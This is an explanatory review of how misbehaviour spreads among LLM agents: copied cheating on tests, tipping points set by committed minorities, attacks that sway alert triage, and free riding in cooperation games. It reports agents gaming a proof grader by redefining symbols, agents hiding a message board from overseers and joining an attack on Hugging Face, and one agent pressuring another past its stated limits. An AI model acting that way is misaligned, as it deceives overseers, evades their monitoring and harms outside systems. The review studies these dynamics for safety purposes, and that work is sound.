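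These figures come from 764 agents on each side, which amounts to only four networks. They also depend heavily on the problem. In networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

In small teams, warnings worked best when there was more than one and the system had not accepted the cheat. With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In a separate experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did if the system had accepted it. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that honest agents have time to warn the team.

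A warning also has to be addressed to the other agents. When an honest agent only left a note in the file saying that it had aborted, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. The honest message in Ozer and colleagues' teams worked better, at least with DeepSeek. It described the same fault the others had found in their own tests and an honest way to deal with it.

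It is harder to know how often agents would give such warnings unprompted. Vaid planted the warnings. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, agents were instructed not to discuss their tasks in the team chat, and only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything there. Most of those posts pointed out a faulty test. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat raised the fraction that posted from 3.2 to 6.3 percent. Ozer and colleagues suggest that agents treated the auditor as someone to report to.

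### A swarm that divided over cheating

In a swarm run by Google DeepMind, many agents warned others without being told to. As Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told each agent not to cheat. The agents could message each other, and every proof that passed the automatic grader went into a library that all of them could read.

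After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the swarm had used it to get false proofs accepted for the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents redefined the symbols in a conjecture so that it became trivially true while its text stayed the same. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs and worked out the method.

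The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine percent were exploiters, which used the trick despite their instructions. Five percent were converts, which hesitated and then cheated. Twenty-four percent were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and alerted others or filed complaints. The remaining 62 percent never noticed the trick.

Excluding the unaware agents, 14 of 38 cheated, or 37 percent. Of the 29 that were reluctant at first, five changed their minds, or 17 percent. That rate is lower than in Vaid's results, but each problem closed after its first accepted solution, so the agents had at most 27 minutes to change their minds. There was also no second swarm without the shared library, so we can't tell how many of the exploiters would have found the trick on their own.

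The converts' reasoning suggests that they began cheating both because it went unpunished and because they were losing to agents that cheated. One saw false proofs pass without consequences and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others kept losing problems to cheats that put in a fraction of the effort. Whistleblowers could warn about the cheating, but they could not win those problems back, remove false proofs or penalise anyone.

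The library spread the exploit but also let honest agents discover the fraud. The behaviour recurred in independent runs, according to The Next Web, but the particular proportions may have been specific to one run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could also see one another misbehave. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they set up their hidden message board in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90 percent joined quickly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.

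OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was that agents adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The 90 percent figure still doesn't measure how a typical agent responds to misbehaving peers. OpenAI's figures support Anderson's suspicion that the agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The board attracted stuck agents and offered them working exploits as well as approval, so nearly all of them might have joined for the exploits alone.

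### Share, local share or a single example

The share of rule-breakers in the whole population explains little of what happened in these cases. In the DeepMind swarm, at least 86 of the 100 agents never used the exploit, but the swarm still filled the library with false proofs. In Vaid's networks, an agent's behaviour depended on whether one of its six neighbours had cheated.

The local share is harder to separate from the number of visible cheats. When Vaid increased the number of accepted cheats from one to three, cheating rose only slightly. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of examples from three to ten, cheating rose from 52 to 85 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 but stayed between 15 and 17 percent with Claude Opus 5. However, all of those examples came from a cheating agent. To measure the effect of the share itself, researchers would need to use tasks where honest work can succeed,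 hold the number of cheats at one, and vary the number of honest submissions around it, which none of these experiments did.

The share probably matters more when agents are choosing an opinion than when they are looking for a method, because one cheat that passes the test is enough to show that the method works, while one dissenting vote shows little about what a group wants. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana, with each model's own preference and the others' preferences stated beforehand. Four of the six followed the others more often when their own vote was public, which suggests they were responding to social pressure as well as to information. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, in earlier work cited in that paper, varied the proportion of peers who disagreed with an agent.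 The probability that the agent changed its opinion rose along an S-shaped curve, with a threshold that differed greatly between models.

Even if the share of well-behaved agents stays the same, this kind of cheating becomes more common as each agent sees more of the others' work. Suppose 95 percent of agents follow the rule, the other 5 percent cheat, and the system accepts the cheaters' work. If gpt-4.1 cheats 9 percent of the time when it sees no accepted cheating and 86 percent when it sees at least one case, its average rate would be 20 percent if it saw the work of three random teammates, 50 percent if it saw the work of 15, and 86 percent if it saw the work of 255.

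## Tipping points: how many bad agents turn a population

A single accepted cheat can spread because other agents see that it works. A shared convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, is harder to overturn, because an agent that abandons it alone only makes trouble for itself. That usually takes a group of committed agents, which keep to one behaviour whatever the others do. In some populations, each added committed agent shifts behaviour a little, while in others little changes until the group reaches a critical size, and then nearly everyone switches.

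### Committed minorities among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different name.

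In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent confederates, between 72 and 100 percent of the other participants had adopted it. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the threshold in these groups probably lay between them.

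Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people remember their recent partners and choose the name that would have matched most of them. Their participants behaved as if they remembered about 12. If 15 percent of partners use the new name, the chance that most of the last 12 used it is 0.07 percent. If 25 percent use it, the chance is 1.4 percent, about twenty times as high. Each person who switches, even briefly, puts the new name into other people's memories, so more of them switch. With a memory of only five partners, the chance at 25 percent would be 10 percent, so the model predicts a lower threshold for people with short memories. Even with memories of more than 100 partners, the predicted threshold stays well below half.

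The 25 percent figure applies to this game, and Centola and colleagues caution against treating it as universal. A later experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, cited in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), showed that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point.

### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play a similar game. Paired agents each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, or its last three in the committed-agent tests with Llama 3 70B. Every population had a "strong" letter, which it usually settled on when it started without a convention, and a "weak" one. The researchers started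 each population in full agreement on one letter and looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could switch it to the other.

| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong letter | To overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

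The thresholds range from 2 to 67 percent, not counting the Llama 3.1 population, which abandoned the weak letter with no committed agents. Populations of the same model can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on which convention they have adopted. It may take many bad agents to dislodge safe behaviour if the population would drift towards it anyway, but one may be enough if safe behaviour is the weak convention.

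These numbers come from trial and error, and we can't tell from them why the thresholds differ so much. To explain that, we need to measure how strongly an agent follows the others and how strongly it prefers one option on its own.

### How conformity can create two stable states

De Marzo and colleagues measured both. In their simulations, each agent holds one of two opinions. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's opinion and prompts it to choose one to support. The agent has no memory, even of its own last answer, and the prompt offers no reward for agreeing.

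To connect this with safety, call the option that the model prefers "good" and the other "bad". Let m be the share of agents choosing good minus the share choosing bad, so m is 1 if all choose good, 0 if they are evenly split and −1 if all choose bad. The probability that an agent chooses good closely follows the curve

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and picks at random, and at high β it nearly always joins the majority. The number h measures the agent's own bias towards good. The table shows the curve for β = 2 and two values of h.

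| Share of others choosing good | Chance of choosing good, h = 0.1 | Chance of choosing good, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 25% | 17% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 75% | 92% | 97% |
| 100% | 99% | 100% |

Suppose that only a quarter of the population chooses good. With h = 0.1, each agent then chooses good 17 percent of the time, so the share falls further. With h = 0.4, each agent does so 40 percent of the time, so the share rises. The population stops changing when agents choose good exactly as often as they see others doing so. In terms of m, this is the self-consistent equation

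m = tanh[β(m + h)].

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation has three solutions, at which 99, 40 and 3 percent of agents choose good. The middle one is unstable, so a population that starts just above 40 percent climbs to 99, and one that starts just below falls to 3. Both end states are stable, so the same agents can end up behaving nearly all well or nearly all badly, depending on where they started. For h = 0.4, the only solution is the one where nearly all agents choose good.

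The boundary between these cases is the bias at which the bad state merges with the unstable one and disappears. At that point the two sides of the equation have equal slopes, which means that β(1 − m²) = 1, or m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this back into the equation gives the critical bias

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, h_c is about 0.27. A population with a smaller bias has two stable states, and one with a larger bias has only the good state. If β is 1 or less, there is only one stable state whatever the bias.

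### How many committed agents it takes

Now add committed agents that always choose bad, with z of them for every ordinary agent. The ordinary agents respond to everyone they see, so the balance they observe is

M = (m − z)/(1 + z),

and they settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. The good state disappears when the slopes are equal again, which now means β(1 − m²) = 1 + z. Solving the two equations together gives the critical ratio of committed to ordinary agents. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, it is about 0.28. The table follows a population of 100 ordinary agents as committed agents join and then leave.

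| Committed agents present | Ordinary agents choosing good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 28 | 83% |
| 29 | 3% |
| 0 again | 3% |

A ratio z of 0.28 means that committed agents make up 22 percent of all agents, not 28 percent. Until they reach that share, someone monitoring average behaviour would see a modest decline and might conclude that the population was coping.

Removing the committed agents doesn't bring the population back, because the bad state is stable without them (an example of hysteresis). Bringing it back would take about 11 agents committed to the good option for every 100 ordinary ones.

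With h = 0.4, the critical ratio rises to about 0.72, or 42 percent of all agents. At that point the share of ordinary agents choosing good falls from nearly 70 percent to about 16 percent. But this bias is above h_c, so the population recovers once the committed agents leave.

Stronger conformity has a mixed effect, as the same equations show for β = 4.

| β | h | Committed share of all agents that tips the good state | After they leave | Share committed to good that restores it |
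|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 22% | Bad state persists | 10% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 42% | Population recovers | None needed |
| 4 | 0.1 | 35% | Bad state persists | 24% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 52% | Bad state persists | 7% |

Agents that closely follow the majority are harder to tip because the majority is well behaved. Once tipped, though, they are more likely to stay that way. A developer who made agents more conformist would therefore make attacks harder, but the effects of a successful attack would last longer.

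De Marzo and colleagues tested the theory by raising and lowering the number of committed agents in a population with 50 ordinary ones. The tipping points they observed clustered around the predicted values. In a separate test with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they added 35 committed agents while the 50 ordinary agents were choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents changed their opinion and kept the new one after the committed agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

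They then fitted β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the pairs were in the region with two stable states, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for ChatGPT. To check the region's boundary, they took 20 pairs for each model and started populations with 95 percent of agents on the side the model did not prefer. Populations inside the predicted region mostly stayed on that side, while those outside it returned to the preferred side.

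Larger groups are unlikely to be safer. When De Marzo and colleagues varied group size from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose, and bias tended to shrink. A small group may also escape a bad state if enough agents happen to choose the good option at once. In the word-matching game, Flint and colleagues found that populations above a critical size follow the deterministic prediction, so chance has little effect.

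### A gradual response in an alert task

Magistrali and Shani found no such jump in an experiment where twelve agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. With no committed agents, honest agents dismissed the alert with a probability of about 0.53. The table compares the rise under attack with forecasts the researchers recorded beforehand.

| Agents committed to dismissing | Share of all 12 | Forecast probability that an honest agent dismisses | Measured |
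|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 42% | 0.680 | 0.685 |

Dismissing the alert would be unsafe if it were genuine. The researchers deliberately made it borderline, so the figures measure how much the attack influenced the agents, not how often they were wrong.

The forecasts used only records of normal operation. Each agent remembers its last five partners, so by chance some agents have seen many dismissals and others few. Magistrali and Shani calculated the average probability of dismissal for each number of remembered dismissals from zero to five. They then calculated how often each number would occur with committed agents present, and looked for the dismissal rate that would lead agents to dismiss at that same rate. This is the same kind of self-consistent calculation as De Marzo and colleagues', with a measured curve in place of tanh.

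The forecasts were within 0.008 of the results. A constant guess of 0.65 would also have passed the researchers' test, which allowed an error of 0.05, but its average error would have been five times as large. The same curve predicted the results of attacks on populations of 24 and 48 agents to within 0.05, although it usually predicted slightly too many dismissals. The method was much less accurate for a second alert, even with a response curve measured for that alert. With half the agents committed, dismissals near the end of the attacks averaged 0.58 to 0.60, but the forecasts were 0.43 and 0.48.

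Testing a single agent with invented histories was less useful, overestimating normal dismissals on the first alert by 0.18. Agents working alone were almost equally likely to dismiss the two alerts, with probabilities of 0.34 and 0.39. In a population where agents couldn't see one another's reasons, the probabilities differed by 0.28 in the opposite direction.

Average behaviour recovered after the attacks, but individual populations were less steady. Magistrali and Shani counted a population as captured when, for three rounds in a row, at least three quarters of its honest agents had dismissed the alert in their latest decision. In one test, all eight populations with six committed agents were captured at some point within 60 rounds, as was one of eight populations with no committed agents. In another test, the researchers removed the committed agents from four captured populations without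 replacing them. All four left the captured state within nine rounds and were captured again some 40 to 50 rounds later. A population with a single stable average can still go through periods of high dismissal by chance, and these are likely to be more frequent when its average dismissal rate is already high.

### What decides between a gradual and an abrupt response

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both theories depend on the slope of the response curve, which is how much an agent's probability of choosing the bad option rises as the share of others choosing it rises. If a one-percentage-point increase in that share raises the probability by less than one point at every starting share, any disturbance shrinks as it passes from agent to agent, and the population has one stable state. If the increase raises the probability by more than one point somewhere on the curve,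 a disturbance there can grow, and a second stable state becomes possible.

The steepest slope in De Marzo and colleagues' formula is β, which was above 1 for every pair with two stable states. Magistrali and Shani calculated a maximum slope of 0.90 for their main alert task, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so they can't completely rule out a second stable state.

A slope below 1 still amplifies an attack. If the slope is s, the agents' responses to one another multiply the direct effect of a small attack by 1/(1 − s). In the alert task, s was about 0.47 in normal operation, so this feedback nearly doubled the effect. At a slope of 0.9, the effect would be ten times as large. As s approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the gradual response turns into a jump. The slope can also change during an attack. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the slope is only about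 0.1 while nearly all agents choose good, so the first ten committed agents have little effect, but it reaches 1 at the tipping point.

Several design choices affect the slope. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw the current opinion of everyone else, while the agents in the alert task remembered only five partners, and a small sample makes it harder to tell a population that is 40 percent bad from one that is 60 percent bad. The randomness of the model's output, which developers set with a number called the temperature, also matters. Magistrali and Shani used a temperature of 0.7 and calculated that their upper limit on the slope would rise to 1.03 at 0.5 and to 1.19 at 0.2, the setting De Marzo and colleagues used, but they ran no populations at those two settings. De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 with their own prompt, so temperature probably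 isn't the main reason for the different results.

An instruction to conform doesn't guarantee a steep curve. The alert task rewarded agents for matching their partners but still produced a gradual response. De Marzo and colleagues' prompt offered no such reward, yet it often produced two stable states.

### Where the committed agents are

In all of these populations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. They used recorded response probabilities from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, because querying the models at every step would have cost too much. The agents played the naming game with pairs of words such as "tall" and "short".

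On a network where a few agents had many connections, the median threshold was 16 percent when the committed agents were in random positions. It fell to 3 percent when they had the best-connected positions and rose to 35 percent when they had the least-connected ones.

These thresholds are almost the same if we count connections instead of agents. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents had 55 connections each on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they accounted for about 16 percent of all connections. The least connected 35 percent, with four or five connections each, accounted for about 16 or 17 percent. The population therefore seems to have tipped when roughly one encounter in six was with a committed agent, whether the committed agents had many connections or few.

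De Marzo and colleagues similarly argue that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group can tip a population without reaching the critical number if it posts more than others or if a platform's algorithm promotes it. An attacker could even show a single agent an invented list of peers.

Restricting who meets whom can also lower the threshold for agents placed at random. With Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the median threshold for overturning the strong word was 29 percent when anyone could meet anyone and 13 percent when each agent had four fixed neighbours. With Llama, the same restriction raised the median from 24 to 31 percent. Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests on fully mixed populations can overstate robustness, and this was true of most but not all of the models they tested.

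### Whether the results apply to safety rules

Most of these experiments use opinions or arbitrary names, and an agent may give up a preference more readily than a rule. One of De Marzo and colleagues' opinion pairs is pizza versus pasta, and they call a population misaligned when it settles on the side its model did not prefer, even if that side is harmless. In their formula, a firmly held rule would act like a large bias h, which raises the threshold and makes recovery more likely.

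Magistrali and Shani tested this with a written policy against dismissing an alert when a required record was missing. With no committed agents, honest agents broke the policy about 1.1 percent of the time. When half of the population silently dismissed the alert every time, the rate stayed at 1.1 percent. When the committed agents also gave reasons, it rose to 4.9 percent. The rule largely held, though a more than fourfold increase in wrongly dismissed alerts could matter to a security team. Rules don't always hold, since the agents in the previous section copied cheating despite explicit instructions.

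Well-established facts can similarly limit a group's influence, but only with some models. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), groups of agents started with various degrees of belief in a claim, from 0 to 100, and then exchanged views. When the claim was that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their average starting belief, while groups running on Gemini 3.5 Flash settled on the average. On debatable questions such as remote work, groups running on any of the four models tested settled on the average.

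The prompts may also produce some of the conformity. Both the naming games and the alert task rewarded matching. De Marzo and colleagues' prompt did not, but it gave the agent almost nothing but a list of votes, so an agent without a strong preference had little except the majority to base its choice on. They tried five wordings, all of which showed only votes. The S-shaped curve appeared with every wording, but β and h changed enough that some pairs might have two stable states under one wording and one under another.

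How much a model conforms can depend on whether agents exchange reasons or only opinions. When Yang showed agents a single neighbour's opinion as a number, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 43 percent of the way towards it and Claude Opus 4.8 moved 15 percent. In six-agent discussions with written arguments, however, the Claude agents converged while the DeepSeek agents kept their differences. A response curve measured with bare votes may therefore give the wrong ranking of models for settings where agents argue. Both models also moved about as far towards a number with no particular source as towards a neighbour's opinion, which suggests that some apparent conformity is just a response to evidence.

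Exchanging reasons is not a reliable defence either. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, six committed agents raised dismissals by 14.0 percentage points when honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons and by 2.8 points when they could. But seeing the reasons also raised dismissals from 56 to 62 percent without any attack, and the committed agents captured all six populations whether or not the reasons were visible.

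Most of the models were small or old, or had little chance to reason. Magistrali and Shani ran all their populations on Llama 3.1 8B. They also screened several Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, but most of these either always dismissed a given alert or never did, which left no variation to forecast from. De Marzo and colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, and GPT-5 mini with reasoning at its minimum. A model that reasoned for longer might notice that a list of votes is poor evidence. But greater capability may not help by itself, since the larger model usually conformed more in all three model families where De Marzo and colleagues compared two sizes.

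None of these studies measured the response curve of a frontier model that was reasoning at length about a safety rule. A developer could measure it with a single agent by giving it the rule and a record of what its peers had supposedly done, then varying the share of peers that broke the rule. A slope well below 1 throughout would be evidence against a tipping point. Magistrali and Shani had trouble with invented histories, so the result may need to be checked against records of real interactions.

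## Whether good conduct survives when few others practise it

The agents in the tipping-point experiments changed their behaviour because they followed one another. Good conduct can also disappear from a population without any agent changing its behaviour. If well-behaved agents earn less for their users than badly behaved ones, users switch, developers copy the agents that sell, and the share of well-behaved agents falls. This often depends on how many agents are already well behaved, because a cooperative agent does well among other cooperators but badly among agents that exploit it.

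### Two games and a threshold

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A defector therefore scores more than a cooperator against either kind of partner. If players meet only once, cooperation cannot spread, however common it is at the start.

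In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, which is worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. If a share p of hunters go for stags and they meet at random, a stag hunter averages 4p and a hare hunter always gets 3, so hunting stags does better once p is above 0.75. This is its invasion threshold, the share above which a strategy outperforms its rival and can spread. Below 0.75, stag hunters dwindle even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stags.

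### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner can turn it into a stag hunt. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose that after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. The table shows the average total score of the strategy on the left.

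| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat loses the first round against a defector and then defects too, so it ends up only 1 point behind what a defector would have scored. Against another tit-for-tat player, it scores 16 points more than a defector would. It comes out ahead when 16p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. If w is the chance of another round, the invasion threshold is

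p = (1 − w) / (3w − 1).

When the chance of another round (w) is 0.7, tit-for-tat players must make up about 27 percent of the population to outscore defectors. At w = 0.5 the threshold is 100 percent, so tit-for-tat never gains an advantage. A defector then scores as much against tit-for-tat players as they score against each other, and more against other defectors than a tit-for-tat player does.

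This result requires retaliation. At w = 0.9, an agent that always cooperates scores 0 against one that always defects, which scores 50. Defectors would earn more than these unconditional cooperators, whatever the share of each in the population.

These thresholds assume that agents meet at random. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that cooperators can also start to spread by clustering. If tit-for-tat agents are so rare that defectors almost never meet one, but a fraction r of the tit-for-tat agents' matches are with each other, they average 30r + 9(1 − r) at w = 0.9, compared with 10 for defectors. They therefore do better when r is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The required fraction is 13 percent at w = 0.7 and 20 percent at w = 0.5, where tit-for-tat could not gain at all in random meetings. With enough clustering, good conduct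 can therefore spread from an overall share close to zero.

### Language models as free riders

Language models may not play like any of these simple strategies. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Agents could choose between a group in which members could pay to reward or punish each other and one in which they could not. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's common pool. The pool grew by 60 percent, and the members shared it equally regardless of how much each had contributed. When all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 23 percent of each token it contributed.

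The researchers counted an agent as a free rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer. By that measure, 69 percent of o1-mini agents and 51 percent of o1-preview agents were free riders. Both are early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Four models that don't reason this way, including GPT-4o, produced no free riders. With o3-mini, another reasoning model, the share was 7 percent at the low reasoning setting, 0 percent at medium and 30 percent at high. Free riding therefore did not rise steadily with more reasoning, and all of these models are now old.

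*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them newer, in four games including the prisoner's dilemma. When players met only once, all the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

Some of this difference may come from the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal. An agent that defects after being told to maximise its points is following its instructions, so developers can't assume that a cooperative default will last once users tell their agents to put the users' interests first.

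### One uncooperative agent in a small group

A single defector can do more damage when a group depends on a shared resource. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of four agents that negotiate and then decide how much to take from a resource such as a fish stock. They gave one agent an uncooperative plan, such as overfishing, lying, making threats or panic buying, and revised the plan as the conversation went on.

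With GPT-5-mini, every fully cooperative group sustained the resource for all 12 rounds. When one agent was uncooperative, only 20 percent of groups did, and the resource lasted six rounds on average. With GPT-4.1-mini, no group with an uncooperative agent sustained the resource to the end. Other models were less reliable even when every agent cooperated. Groups running on Mistral-7B, a small model, exhausted the resource after one round with or without an uncooperative agent.

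Agents that grabbed resources early or took too much caused the quickest collapses. An agent that punished others did the least damage, because it acted only when someone else had broken the rules. Replacing one agent in a group of four lowers p, the share of well-behaved agents, from 1 to 0.75, the smallest possible change. A larger group might tolerate one greedy member, but these experiments did not test that.

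The effect of the share is less clear when agents merely start with different attitudes. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, started groups with all altruistic, half altruistic or all selfish agents. An altruistic agent might start out believing that it should preserve the lake for future generations, and a selfish one that it should catch as much as possible while fish were abundant. The agents could then abandon these beliefs, because they could see how others fared, punish them and vote on a common rule.

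When fish were scarce, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 sustained the lake longer if they started altruistic, while smaller models failed early whatever the mixture of altruists and other agents. When fish were plentiful, the choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival time and the mixture only 2 percent. Some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved. A higher share of altruists was therefore not always safer, and a developer who changed only the mixture might see little improvement.

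### When a target needs enough contributors

Some tasks fail unless enough agents do their part. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to build up a pool of 120. Each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and an equal share of the target is 20 units over the whole game. If the pool misses the target, all the players lose what they have left with a probability that the researchers set.

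The share of contributors a group needs depends on how much each is willing to contribute, as the table shows for groups in which everyone else contributes nothing.

| Each contributor pays | Contributors needed out of six | Each contributor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 20 |
| 24 | 5 | 16 |
| 30 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 | 3 | 0 |

When agents contribute no more than their fair share, one agent's shortfall is enough to make the group miss its target. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed exactly 20 units, and groups of six Gemini agents always succeeded. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, two short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly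 more than they had to and could still reach the target with a Qwen agent among them. A small safety margin can therefore make a group less dependent on every member.

Generous partners can also encourage free riding. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units when playing with copies of itself, but only 10.5 alongside five Grok 4.20 agents, which made the group safer by contributing far more than their share.

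Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted players that never contributed, so the group could not reach its target. The models still contributed some of their 40 units, on average about 8 for Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna, 14 for Gemini, 30 for Qwen and 31 for Grok. Claude, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini almost completely stopped once the record of contributions showed that the target was out of reach, but Qwen and Grok continued. Good conduct can thus persist for a while when no other agent practises it, though the agent that does so is left worse off.

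This good conduct may be little more than a habit, however. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss, so contributing helped nobody. When the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk. They still contributed about a fair share at a 10 percent risk, although the group would have been better off on average if nobody had contributed.

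### Copying whoever earns the most

Whether contributors survive also depends on whom they compete with. In a group that shares one pool, all members face the same outcome, so the member that contributes least has the highest expected payoff unless everyone is certain to lose everything. Free riding therefore spreads if agents copy the most successful member of their own group. If they compare themselves with agents in other groups, a free rider that made its group fail may look less successful than a contributor whose group reached the target.

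Huynh and colleagues simulated this process using the payoffs they had measured. In a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than its partners. When a failed group had a 90 percent chance of losing everything, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the model was chosen at random. With 30 agents mixing randomly, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened at a population of seven or eight.

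The winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the competing models, so these rankings may not hold elsewhere. But the reason for the difference applies more widely. A company that kept the highest-scoring agent from each team would risk selecting free riders, even if teams of contributors did better overall.

### Institutions that protect a lone cooperator

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to make cooperation advantageous without changing the agents' goals. They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection, starting with equal shares of the six models and letting those with higher payoffs become more common.

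| Institution | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's past games | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the games of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated, when there was no institution such as repetition, mediation or contracts. When one of these was in place, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other.

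Contracts and mediation can lower the invasion threshold to zero. In the earlier game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose two agents can sign a contract that makes a defector give a cooperating partner 3 points. A cooperator then scores 3 whatever the partner does, while a defector scores 2 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so both signatories do best by cooperating. If either agent refuses to sign, the contract has no effect and both defect, scoring 1 each. An agent willing to sign therefore averages 3p + (1 − p), where p is the share of other agents willing to sign, and an agent that refuses always scores 1. Willing agents score higher on average whenever p is above zero.

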